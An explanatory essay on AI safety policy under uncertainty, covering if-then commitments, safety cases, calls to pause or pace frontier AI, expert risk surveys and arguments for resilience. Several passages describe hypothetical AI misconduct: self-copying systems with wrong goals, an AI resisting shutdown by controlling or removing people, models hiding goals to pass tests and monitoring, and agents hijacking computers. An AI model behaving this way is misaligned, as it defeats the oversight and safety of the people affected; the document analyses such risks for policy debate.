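In the example, the test result arrives before anyone has to decide. Governments rarely get their evidence that early, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed to this survey of the evidence, which is chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and grew out of a 2023 summit of governments on AI safety. It makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench useless or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), added that if capabilities leapt suddenly, it could be impossible to reduce the risk at all by the time the evidence was strong.

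A government that simply waits for better evidence could know little more in three years than it does now, and face much more capable systems. AI models improve from month to month, while major laws usually take years. Developers know what safety problems arose in training and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this to themselves. A company that delays a release for more tests may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

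Uncertainty about the size of the risk favours early measures that mainly produce evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues for what it calls process regulation, which prepares for better-informed decisions later. On this view, the main task for now is to get better at finding, studying and debating risks, and getting every substantive rule right can wait. The paper points out that early research on global warming and the ozone hole predicted damage before anyone had detected it. If governments had insisted on seeing the damage first, they would have started later.

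Requirements to test models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers all belong to this category, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce some of them. Such rules can still be a mistake, because they cost money and may produce paperwork from which a government learns nothing. But the government can repeal them, and it will probably have learned something by then.

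Some companies have already acted on uncertainty alone. In 2025 several of them released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although they had not shown that the models were dangerous. Adding safeguards costs much less than cancelling a model, so the companies needed much less evidence to justify it.

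Today's tests are closer to the weak test in the example than to the perfect one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues find that test results before release do not reliably predict how risky a model will be in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Nobody knows what share of dangers current tests miss, and whether testing first is wise depends largely on that share.

### What Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for

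*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, proposes a full programme for this situation. Its 25 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman, and leading computer scientists from the United States, Canada and China. They describe how an AI system with the wrong goals might gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across the world's servers. They do not claim to know that this will happen, and note that researchers have no consensus on exactly how extreme risks arise. But they argue that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

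The largest request in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" is that big technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The paper estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. The research would include finding ways to catch AI systems that produce false but convincing answers, to understand how models reach decisions, and to predict dangerous capabilities before training. A third of the budget is a lot to spend on a danger that might not be real, so this request fits the "low cost" argument less well than testing does. Some of the spending would pay for itself. Anthropic, for example, counts training on human feedback as safety research, and that technique also makes models more commercially valuable.

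The paper's central proposal for governments is a set of rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements would begin at once if progress were fast and relax if it were slow, so legislators would not have to agree on a forecast. Governments would need information from inside the companies to know when AI had reached a milestone, so the paper recommends registration of the most powerful systems, monitoring of supercomputers, and outside auditors with full access to a model from the start of its development.

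Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof. They reasoned that tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out, since a model that lacked it in testing may show it after small changes. They therefore wanted developers of the most powerful systems to present a safety case, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the developer's plans keep the risk within limits the government sets.

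How strict this would be depends on those limits. A developer can easily make the case for a weak model, because it cannot do much harm, but making the case for a stronger one may be impossible at present. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid particular harmful behaviour. A regulator who demanded such assurances from the leading companies would in effect be ordering a pause. Accepting a reasonable-sounding argument instead would change little.

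The paper asks governments to build the capacity to order a pause, but it does not ask for an immediate one. It says governments should be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, limit what those systems may do unsupervised, and halt work in response to worrying capabilities until protections are ready. Until laws provide these powers, the paper asks companies to publish detailed if-then commitments and let independent experts examine them.

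### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. Most of the primer works through one example, an AI model that gives expert advice on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and even fewer of them want to. A model that could stand in for a human expert would give that knowledge to anyone with access to the model.

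The tripwire in the example is a model's ability to guide a malicious novice so well that he has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky suggests that the novice might have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might be anything above 10 percent. Without such details, a company could argue indefinitely about whether a model had reached the tripwire.

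In the ideal test, researchers would give some novices the model and others only ordinary sources such as textbooks and search engines, ask both groups to build the weapon, and compare the results. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes. Volunteers could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials. Researchers could have a human expert play a future AI, advise novices through a chat window, and note where the advice helped most. They could then turn those conversations into quick automated tests of real models.

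In practice most tests are simpler still, such as sets of questions on chemistry and biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good adviser. But a high score doesn't show that a model would be useful to a terrorist, because it might have seen similar questions in training, or know the theory but be unable to spot a problem with someone's equipment from a photograph. Testers also have to try hard to get the model to perform well, because a different prompt or some extra training may bring out an ability they missed.

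Because the tests are so rough, Karnofsky recommends a safety margin. The "then" part of the commitment should begin when tests suggest the tripwire is fairly near, before anyone is sure that a model has crossed it. In the earlier formula, a wider margin reduces *m*, the share of dangers that get through, but it also causes more false alarms.

The protections in the example address two ways a terrorist could get the advice. First, he might get the model to give it to him, since users can often get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The developer would therefore have to make sure that even a determined user reliably failed, for instance by having other AI systems monitor conversations, and would ask specialists to try to break these defences. Second, the terrorist might steal the model's weights and remove the refusal training himself, so the developer would also need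 security strong enough to make theft by a terrorist group highly unlikely.

If the developer cannot provide this protection, it must not release the model or even store it. That usually means stopping development earlier, once the warning signs appear, because a company that trains past the tripwire already has a model it must not keep. The stop lasts until the protections are ready. Having them ready in advance avoids any delay, which gives the company a commercial reason to start work on them early. Karnofsky hoped that companies would then compete on safety.

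Bengio, Clare and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and many of these frameworks are built around if-then commitments. The commitments vary a good deal in what the "then" part requires. OpenAI's framework called for halting further development at its highest risk level until safeguards met a set standard. Amazon's required only that the company not release a model publicly without appropriate protections. There is little evidence on how well the frameworks work, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, according to an updated version of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

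Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would not be enough, because competition would eventually overwhelm them. He saw them as prototypes that regulators could learn from. He suggested that early commitments include an escape clause releasing a company if a rival without such commitments came close to building more capable models. The clause is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But it makes the promise weakest in a close race, when a pause may matter most.

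### Agreement without a shared forecast

Karnofsky claims that people can support an if-then commitment without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who expects AI to give expert weapons advice next year can support it because they expect it to bring strong protections soon, while someone who thinks this is decades away, or will never happen, can support it because they expect it to require little more than some tests.

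This is a real advantage over a pause that begins now, which would require sceptics to accept the full burden because of a forecast they reject. But people who fear AI will want a low tripwire and a wide safety margin, and people who don't will want the opposite, so some of the argument about the size of the risk will become an argument about where to set them. Karnofsky accepts that the commitments cannot satisfy everybody. No test can entirely exclude a dangerous capability, so people who think the danger is huge and imminent may never find the safety margin wide enough. Some enthusiasts for innovation, meanwhile, doubt that anyone can usefully weigh a technology's harms and benefits in advance.

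He also argues that if-then commitments best suit catastrophes that people can foresee and prevent, such as a terrorist attack with a known kind of weapon. They suit gradual harms less well, because there may be no single model that crosses a line, and they can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Strong security for model weights might still help against some of those dangers.

In 2023 Rohin Shah argued for a conditional pause over an unconditional one, starting from a similar point about support. He thought most people could accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI system. The more closely the condition for stopping follows actual harm, the less opposition it meets, and nobody has to give up anything they are already doing. He also argued that a later pause would give safety researchers more powerful models to study and give society more experience with those models in use,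 which he thought would be particularly helpful for dealing with misuse. He guessed, though he was very uncertain, that a later pause would last longer, because clearer evidence of danger would strengthen the will to keep it going.

Shah saw advantages in the unconditional pause too. It is easier to explain to the public, gives companies less to manipulate, and is less likely to start too late. He thought a strict enough tripwire, such as a rule to stop once an AI agent passed ten of METR's tests of self-copying, could make the risk of a late start tiny.

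Some of these reasons weaken as models improve. A pause that began today would leave researchers with much more capable models to study than a pause in 2023 would have, so there is less to gain by waiting for better ones. The political advantage also shrinks as models approach the tripwire, because a company about to reach it would have to give something up and would probably object much as it would to an unconditional pause. Shah's argument about public support is strongest when legislators write the rule early, while companies still expect the stop to be far off.

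### Many measures at once

Will MacAskill's alternative to MIRI's strategy combines technical research, rules for companies, monitoring of computing power, and ways to slow the rapid progress that could follow once AI automates AI research. He expects each measure to help a little, and considers many of them easy wins. He thinks this approach suits a risk of AI takeover that is "high, but not extremely high", for example 1 to 40 percent.

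Small improvements can add up. In another invented example, the risk is 20 percent and ten separate measures each remove a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together they leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, of the original risk, which is 7 percent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this idea defence-in-depth and compare it with using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infectious disease, where each measure is imperfect but a germ has to get past all of them.

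MacAskill worries that the demand for a halt draws people away from such work. He recalls a conversation with someone who took the risk very seriously and could have doubled all charitable funding for AI safety, but who thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, considered that hopeless, and was annoyed to hear about it. MacAskill also fears that people who hear that only a decades-long ban can save them will give up or accept bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development so much that a small group could seize power. One conversation is weak evidence for an effect on public opinion, and MacAskill himself is unsure whether MIRI's campaign does more harm than good. A loud demand for a halt might also make regulation look moderate. His point about trade-offs is stronger, because a measure that reduces the risk from AI systems can increase the risk from the people who control them.

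The many-measures approach is weakest where the measures share an assumption. The calculation that cut the risk from 20 percent to 7 is right only if each measure still removes a tenth of the remaining risk after the others have failed. An AI system that can hide its goals might pass its tests, behave well under monitoring and give subtly bad help with alignment research. Ten measures that can all fail for this same reason could offer little more protection than one. In that case, measures that do not rely on the system's honesty, such as tight security or limits on computing power, are worth more than their individual effects suggest.

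In 2023, Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until someone had built a very powerful system. It concluded that people should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they are not. Taken seriously, that standard is stricter than an if-then commitment triggered by test results, which lets a developer continue until tests suggest that danger is near. Anthropic's standard would require positive evidence of safety, not just a lack of alarming results, before a developer built a system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

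## The case for slowing or pausing without confidence in catastrophe

If developers need positive evidence of safety before they build a system that could cause a catastrophe, and nobody can yet produce such evidence, they have to stop. This is the most direct argument for a pause that makes no prediction of disaster. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI could do harm that nobody can undo, such as human extinction or a lasting loss of human control.
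2. Nobody can show that the systems companies are trying to build will be safe.
3. Whoever builds a system that could do such harm should have to show that it is safe. Other people should not have to show that it is dangerous.
4. Companies should therefore stop until they can show it.

Neither of the first two premises includes a probability, so a person who puts the risk at 3 percent can accept both. The third premise assigns the burden of proof. Because the evidence is inconclusive, that assignment decides the policy, and companies can continue only if the burden falls on critics.

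The usual reason for placing the burden of proof on companies is that wrongly continuing would do far more harm than wrongly pausing. In the previous section's invented example, pausing without a test was better whenever the chance of danger was above 20 percent. If the harm from the catastrophe were set at 100,000 instead of 1,000, that threshold would fall to 0.2 percent. A developer would then have to show that the chance of danger was below one in 500, and nobody has evidence that precise.

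This reasoning assumes that a pause wastes time and money but does nothing irreversible. If stopping let a more reckless builder reach superintelligence first, the pause could also end in extinction, and its supporters would share the burden of proof.

### Bengio's version

Yoshua Bengio made this argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). He starts from the premise, which he considers indisputable, that nobody knows how to ensure that an AI as capable as people, or more so, would behave as its developers intend. Critics had given him many reasons not to worry, but none had a method that demonstrably controlled even the advanced systems of the time. Because so much is at stake, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

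Bengio describes how a catastrophe might happen. An AI that wanted to keep running might try to control or get rid of the people who could switch it off. Someone could deliberately give it the goal of staying on, or the goal could arise as a side effect of a harmless-looking task. Bengio uses this account to show that catastrophe is plausible, without claiming that it is likely.

The only estimate of extinction risk he cites comes from a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 percent. He trusts such figures somewhat, as he does economists' long-term predictions, but says policy should not be based on them alone. Still, he thinks 5 percent is enough to answer critics who compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what we do. A 5 percent chance is not tiny, and a loss can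 be unacceptable without being infinite.

He also treats uncertainty about timing as a reason to start early. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, himself included, thought such abilities were decades away. Treaties can take decades to put in place, so he does not want governments to wait until they are sure human-level AI is close.

Bengio's conclusion is milder than the fourth step above. He writes that if humanity could decide as one, it could refuse any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an uncontrolled AI. But companies and countries are racing each other, so he asks for regulation, treaties and heavy investment in safety research. He would accept slower progress and "find the cure for cancer a bit later". The four-step argument leaves out a premise he recognizes, that somebody must be able to make everyone stop.

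### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

Bengio had already signed an open letter calling for a pause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they said governments should impose it if the companies did not agree quickly.

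The signatories raised the dangers as questions, asking whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. They held that developers should build powerful systems only once people are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". The larger a system's possible effects, the better justified this confidence had to be. Laboratories and outside experts would spend the pause writing shared safety rules, strict enough that any system following them would be safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

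A six-month pause would have met the letter's demand, but the letter's principle might have required a company to wait for decades. None of the leading companies paused.

In October 2025 FLI published a much shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which set conditions for ending the stop instead of setting a minimum period. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A short introduction lists concerns including economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and threats to national security, with "potential human extinction" last. People could therefore sign without thinking extinction was likely, for instance just because they believed the public should have a say.

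Russell described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers say it has a significant chance of causing extinction. He did not regard it as a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His argument relies on the developers' forecast, so he does not have to defend one of his own. He made the same argument in December 2026, when he compared the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* quotes him as saying that the companies themselves tell everyone there is a good chance human life ends if they succeed.

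Russell's description fits how governments treat new medicines, which nobody calls banned because companies regularly show that their drugs are safe. Nobody can yet show that superintelligence is safe, so for now the prohibition would work as a ban, though it would not apply to less capable AI. It would also be hard to tell when the prohibition applies, since a company that trains a somewhat more capable model each year may not know which one will be superintelligent.

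### Preparing to slow down

The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, makes a more modest request. The signatories, who include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, ask the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political means of slowing AI development. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but in their view there is "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control it, so society may need the option to buy time. Competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the means to slow everyone together.

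Shivam stresses in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the employees' statement does not call for a pause or for slowing today's models, and that it does not outline what the new mechanisms should look like. The statement also names no capability that would trigger a slowdown, so in the terms of an if-then commitment, these employees want governments to prepare the response before anyone has agreed on the trigger.

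Building the tools to slow AI takes much less agreement than a pause. A government that saw only a one in ten chance of ever wanting to slow AI should still pay for them if having them then would be worth more than ten times their cost. It need not accept that companies bear the burden of proof, or that catastrophe is likely. Some signatories are far more alarmed than the text they signed would suggest. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world is "locked in a deadly race" and must coordinate to survive.

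The signatories are a self-selected group, but they are well placed to see whether AI is speeding up research inside their companies. Their employers may gain from a slowdown that applies to everyone. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. This possible gain makes the companies' support somewhat weaker evidence of how dangerous they think the technology is.

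### Amodei's three steps

By September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. He guessed that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster far short of extinction, but he thought it was reason enough to slow down.

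Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators employee-level access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. He considers this the key step because without it nobody could verify that a company had slowed down. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments seek similar coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

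Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but the other two depend on people it does not control. Amodei believed that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the work he wanted done in that time: alignment, interpretability, testing, and more careful operations within the companies themselves.

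In November he proposed five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit is the most concrete. Under it, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a company that built a substantially more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a competent authority could extend the wait considerably.

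Under this rule the restriction ends automatically unless the authority extends it, so an official who is unsure has to find a reason to intervene. A rule built on Bengio's argument would keep the restriction in place until the company had shown that the model was safe. Amodei's position on stopping altogether also lets development continue by default. He believes that people can build AI safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, whereas Bengio wants that safety demonstrated.

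Anthropic also began to apply a version of the rules to itself. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR have had near-employee access since mid-October. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, at most a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to impose. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January 2027. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models through the autumn. Anthropic released two in November, the month it first sold shares to the public. These releases are consistent with Amodei's insistence that he never asked for a halt, and they also show that a company may have to give up little to say it is pacing itself.

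### How rivals and governments responded

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him in general terms. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter and now runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

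In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could hardly keep control of AI that improved itself without limits. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, Wang said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had asked all AI laboratories to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving customers rather than to self-improving AI. Doing so could slow automated research without pausing anything the public uses, but someone would have to check how companies use their chips.

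President Trump's refusal came within days of Amodei's essay. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports his view that the country needed only a smart president. In China, Alberto writes that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

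At the end of September Trump nevertheless signed an accord with six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The voluntary accord deals mainly with safety checks inside the companies and by outside auditors. On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. These commitments amount to part of Amodei's first step, but neither limits how fast anyone may train a more capable model.

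Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than Amodei with a bill that he introduced in September and promised to revive in January. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, it would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and make companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators had set safety requirements. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, break up companies that disobeyed, and let courts imprison their executives for decades. The pause starts from the burden-of-proof argument, since companies would have to stop before the rules were set. The permanent ban does not follow from that argument, because developers could never lift it by proving their systems safe.

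The bill's prospects are uncertain. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders want to pass some kind of AI law. Trump could veto it. TechRadar points out that regulators would also have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence.

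### Do risk estimates predict policies?

MacAskill said he knew of nobody who put the risk at 10 percent and also thought that only a global moratorium would reduce it. Lukas Gloor had argued in June 2024, in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, that a pause could be right at even lower odds. Gloor thinks a five-year pause would clearly be worthwhile if there were a robust argument that it would cut the risk from 5 percent to 4, even though people whom AI might have saved would die in those years. He complained that people spend too much time arguing about how high the risk is and too little about whether a pause would lower it.

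Gloor gives no figures for the lives on each side, but we can make a rough estimate. With about 8 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk is equivalent to 80 million deaths. About 60 million people die each year, or 300 million in five years. If we count only people alive today, the pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented if AI would otherwise have prevented more than about a quarter of those 300 million. Most new technologies would fall far short of that, but Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. The case for Gloor's pause is much stronger if we also count future generations.

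Gloor puts the risk at 70 percent, so he is not the kind of person MacAskill had never met. He shows only that such a person would be consistent. Hinton comes closer, because he puts the risk at 10 to 20 percent and signed the 2025 statement. But he also helped write the 2023 proposals for more safety research, audits and licensing, so he evidently thinks measures other than a prohibition would help too.

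MacAskill's remark may therefore be true, but a person can support a pause without rejecting every other measure. Unlike Hinton, Amodei considers a pause undesirable, although WPXI reports that in 2025 he saw a one in four chance of things going "really, really badly". His figure may include outcomes short of extinction, so it is not strictly comparable with Hinton's. Even so, nobody could have guessed from the two numbers which man had called for a prohibition.

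A survey is better evidence of what most experts think than the views of a few prominent people. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about both risk and speed, and Bengio took his 5 percent from this survey. They asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removed the fear of losing a race, which is one of the main reasons people give for opposing a slowdown, but there was still no majority for one. About a third preferred slower progress, slightly more preferred faster progress, and the rest chose the current speed. Very few wanted progress to be much slower. These totals do not show whether the researchers who gave high estimates of the risk also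 wanted to slow down. The answers are also three years old, from before AI did much of the companies' research.

For his 2025 survey, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain AI safety ideas and how they reacted to arguments for and against worrying. He found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that some things, such as power, help with nearly any goal.

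At least 57 percent of Field's experts thought the risk deserved concern but had not heard of the term, since at most 21 percent could have been both concerned and familiar with it. The idea it names is central to most accounts of how AI would come to threaten humanity. Some of these people may have known it under another name, but many experts seem to worry about catastrophe without relying on a detailed story of how it would happen. The least concerned experts also knew the fewest such ideas, perhaps because learning about them makes people worry, or perhaps because worried people read more about them. The sample is small, and agreeing that researchers should be concerned does not amount to supporting a pause.

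Neither survey's headline results show how people's risk estimates, reasons and preferred policies are related. A better survey would ask the same people about all three, and also how much they expect a pause to lower the risk. If Gloor is right, that expected reduction should predict support for a pause better than their risk estimates do.

### No agreed way to slow down

Critics can grant everything above and still object that these calls do not explain how a slowdown would happen. The objection is strongest against the 2023 letter, which asked competing companies to stop together and governments to step in if they refused, but gave neither a way to check who had complied. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* acknowledge that the necessary tools do not exist. Even FLI, which published the two earlier calls, now wants more than general appeals. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), its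 president welcomed talk of pacing at the United Nations in September and added that the situation "requires practical solutions".

Aguirre's proposals put the burden of proof on AI companies. He wants every country to license them and require them to guarantee that a system is controllable and safe, both before developing it and before releasing it. Executives would be criminally liable for serious harm, and companies that failed to meet basic requirements would lose access to the country's market. A country could start doing this without waiting for a treaty. But losing a small market may not deter a company that hopes to build superintelligence, and exclusion would not stop it from developing the system at home. Also, no one can give the guarantee he wants, so regulators would still have to set a limit on acceptable risk.

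Bengio replies that a treaty would require countries to share an interest in it and to be able to verify each other's compliance. They would share that interest if they understood that harm from an uncontrolled AI would cross borders. Verification is difficult because software is easy to change and hide, so he suggests building controls into the most advanced chips that let them run only code approved by an authority both sides have chosen. Governments could enforce this through the few companies able to make such chips. He admits that much cheaper training methods, or the theft of a finished system, could defeat these controls.

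The July signatories argue that the lack of a ready mechanism is also a reason to start building one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, supports the effort but warns that it works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

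These replies justify work on verification much better than they justify an immediate pause. A government can fund chip controls and place evaluators in companies while still unsure about the danger. It can also order a pause on its own territory, but whether that would lower the risk depends on what companies in other countries then do.

An early campaign may also use up public support. One reader answered Gloor by imagining a huge campaign to stop GPT-5 because it might kill everyone. The campaign fails, the model comes out, nothing terrible happens, and the same thing happens with the next two models. By the time a dangerous system arrives, nobody takes the idea of a pause seriously. Gloor agreed that timing matters. So far the record is mixed. Companies ignored the 2023 letter and trained much stronger models without a catastrophe, yet by 2026 many of their leaders were calling for the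 means to slow down, though they were careful to say that they did not want a pause.

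## The case that uncertainty supports resilience and not restriction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that nobody can estimate the chance of human extinction from AI well enough to justify restricting its development. Campaigners for a pause treat the same ignorance as a reason to hold companies back. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts AI models must therefore explain its reasons to the public, and it cannot do so by citing a probability that experts cannot explain.

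### Where a probability could come from

Insurers estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Their choice of which drivers to compare may change the estimate by 20 percent or so, which they can tolerate. There are no past cases of extinction from AI to count. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as substitutes, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

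A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They work out how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and they use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact must be to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is much shakier than the physics of asteroids and doesn't address loss of control.

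That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people trained and practised in predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. AI experts at the 75th percentile said 12 percent, at least a hundred times the figure from superforecasters at the 25th.

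A good record in other fields also doesn't show a government which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that he reports any risk below 1 percent as 1 percent, even if it is one in a million. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better one had a 95 percent chance of coming out ahead on the logarithmic score, a common measure of accuracy. This assumes that the two answer different questions, drawn evenly from the whole range of probabilities. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1 percent, somewhat over a thousand would be enough. Exaggerated tail risks are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor claim, but nobody has a thousand past cases that resemble extinction by AI.

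They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it. They set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof is on campaigners, who use high estimates to justify restrictions. Bengio puts that burden on AI companies instead.

Narayanan and Kapoor give governments good reason not to restrict AI just because survey respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent. They also claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader objected that this claim is itself a confident prediction about something they say nobody can predict. The claim needs separate reasons, and they gave some the following year.

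### Defences that help either way

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that took decades to change the economy. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero, but research might settle the question. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. Research can't settle the chance of nuclear war in the same way, because that chance depends on how future events unfold.

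If misalignment resembles the asteroid, governments should pay for better measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to fund research on how criminals actually use AI, monitor failures, and support joint projects between researchers who disagree. But the comparison is only partly right, because nobody can measure the future choices of companies and governments.

Measures against one danger can also make another worse. If superintelligence is coming, restricting control of powerful AI to a few closely watched companies may help. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy gives those companies too much power and leaves everyone else with weaker tools to defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, so they look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view is right.

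"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience as the main strategy, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks, including unforeseen ones. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so the paper favors improving email filters and browsers over relying on the model to refuse. Against biological weapons, it recommends controlling access to dangerous materials and equipment. It also supports early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, transparency rules for AI developers, and more technical experts in government. The paper calls these "no regret" policies, and many supporters of if-then commitments want the same things.

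They reject nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI. It includes licences, export controls, and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The knowledge needed to train models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would have to enforce the limits more and more harshly. If a thief leaked a powerful model, a society that had relied on those limits would have few other defences.

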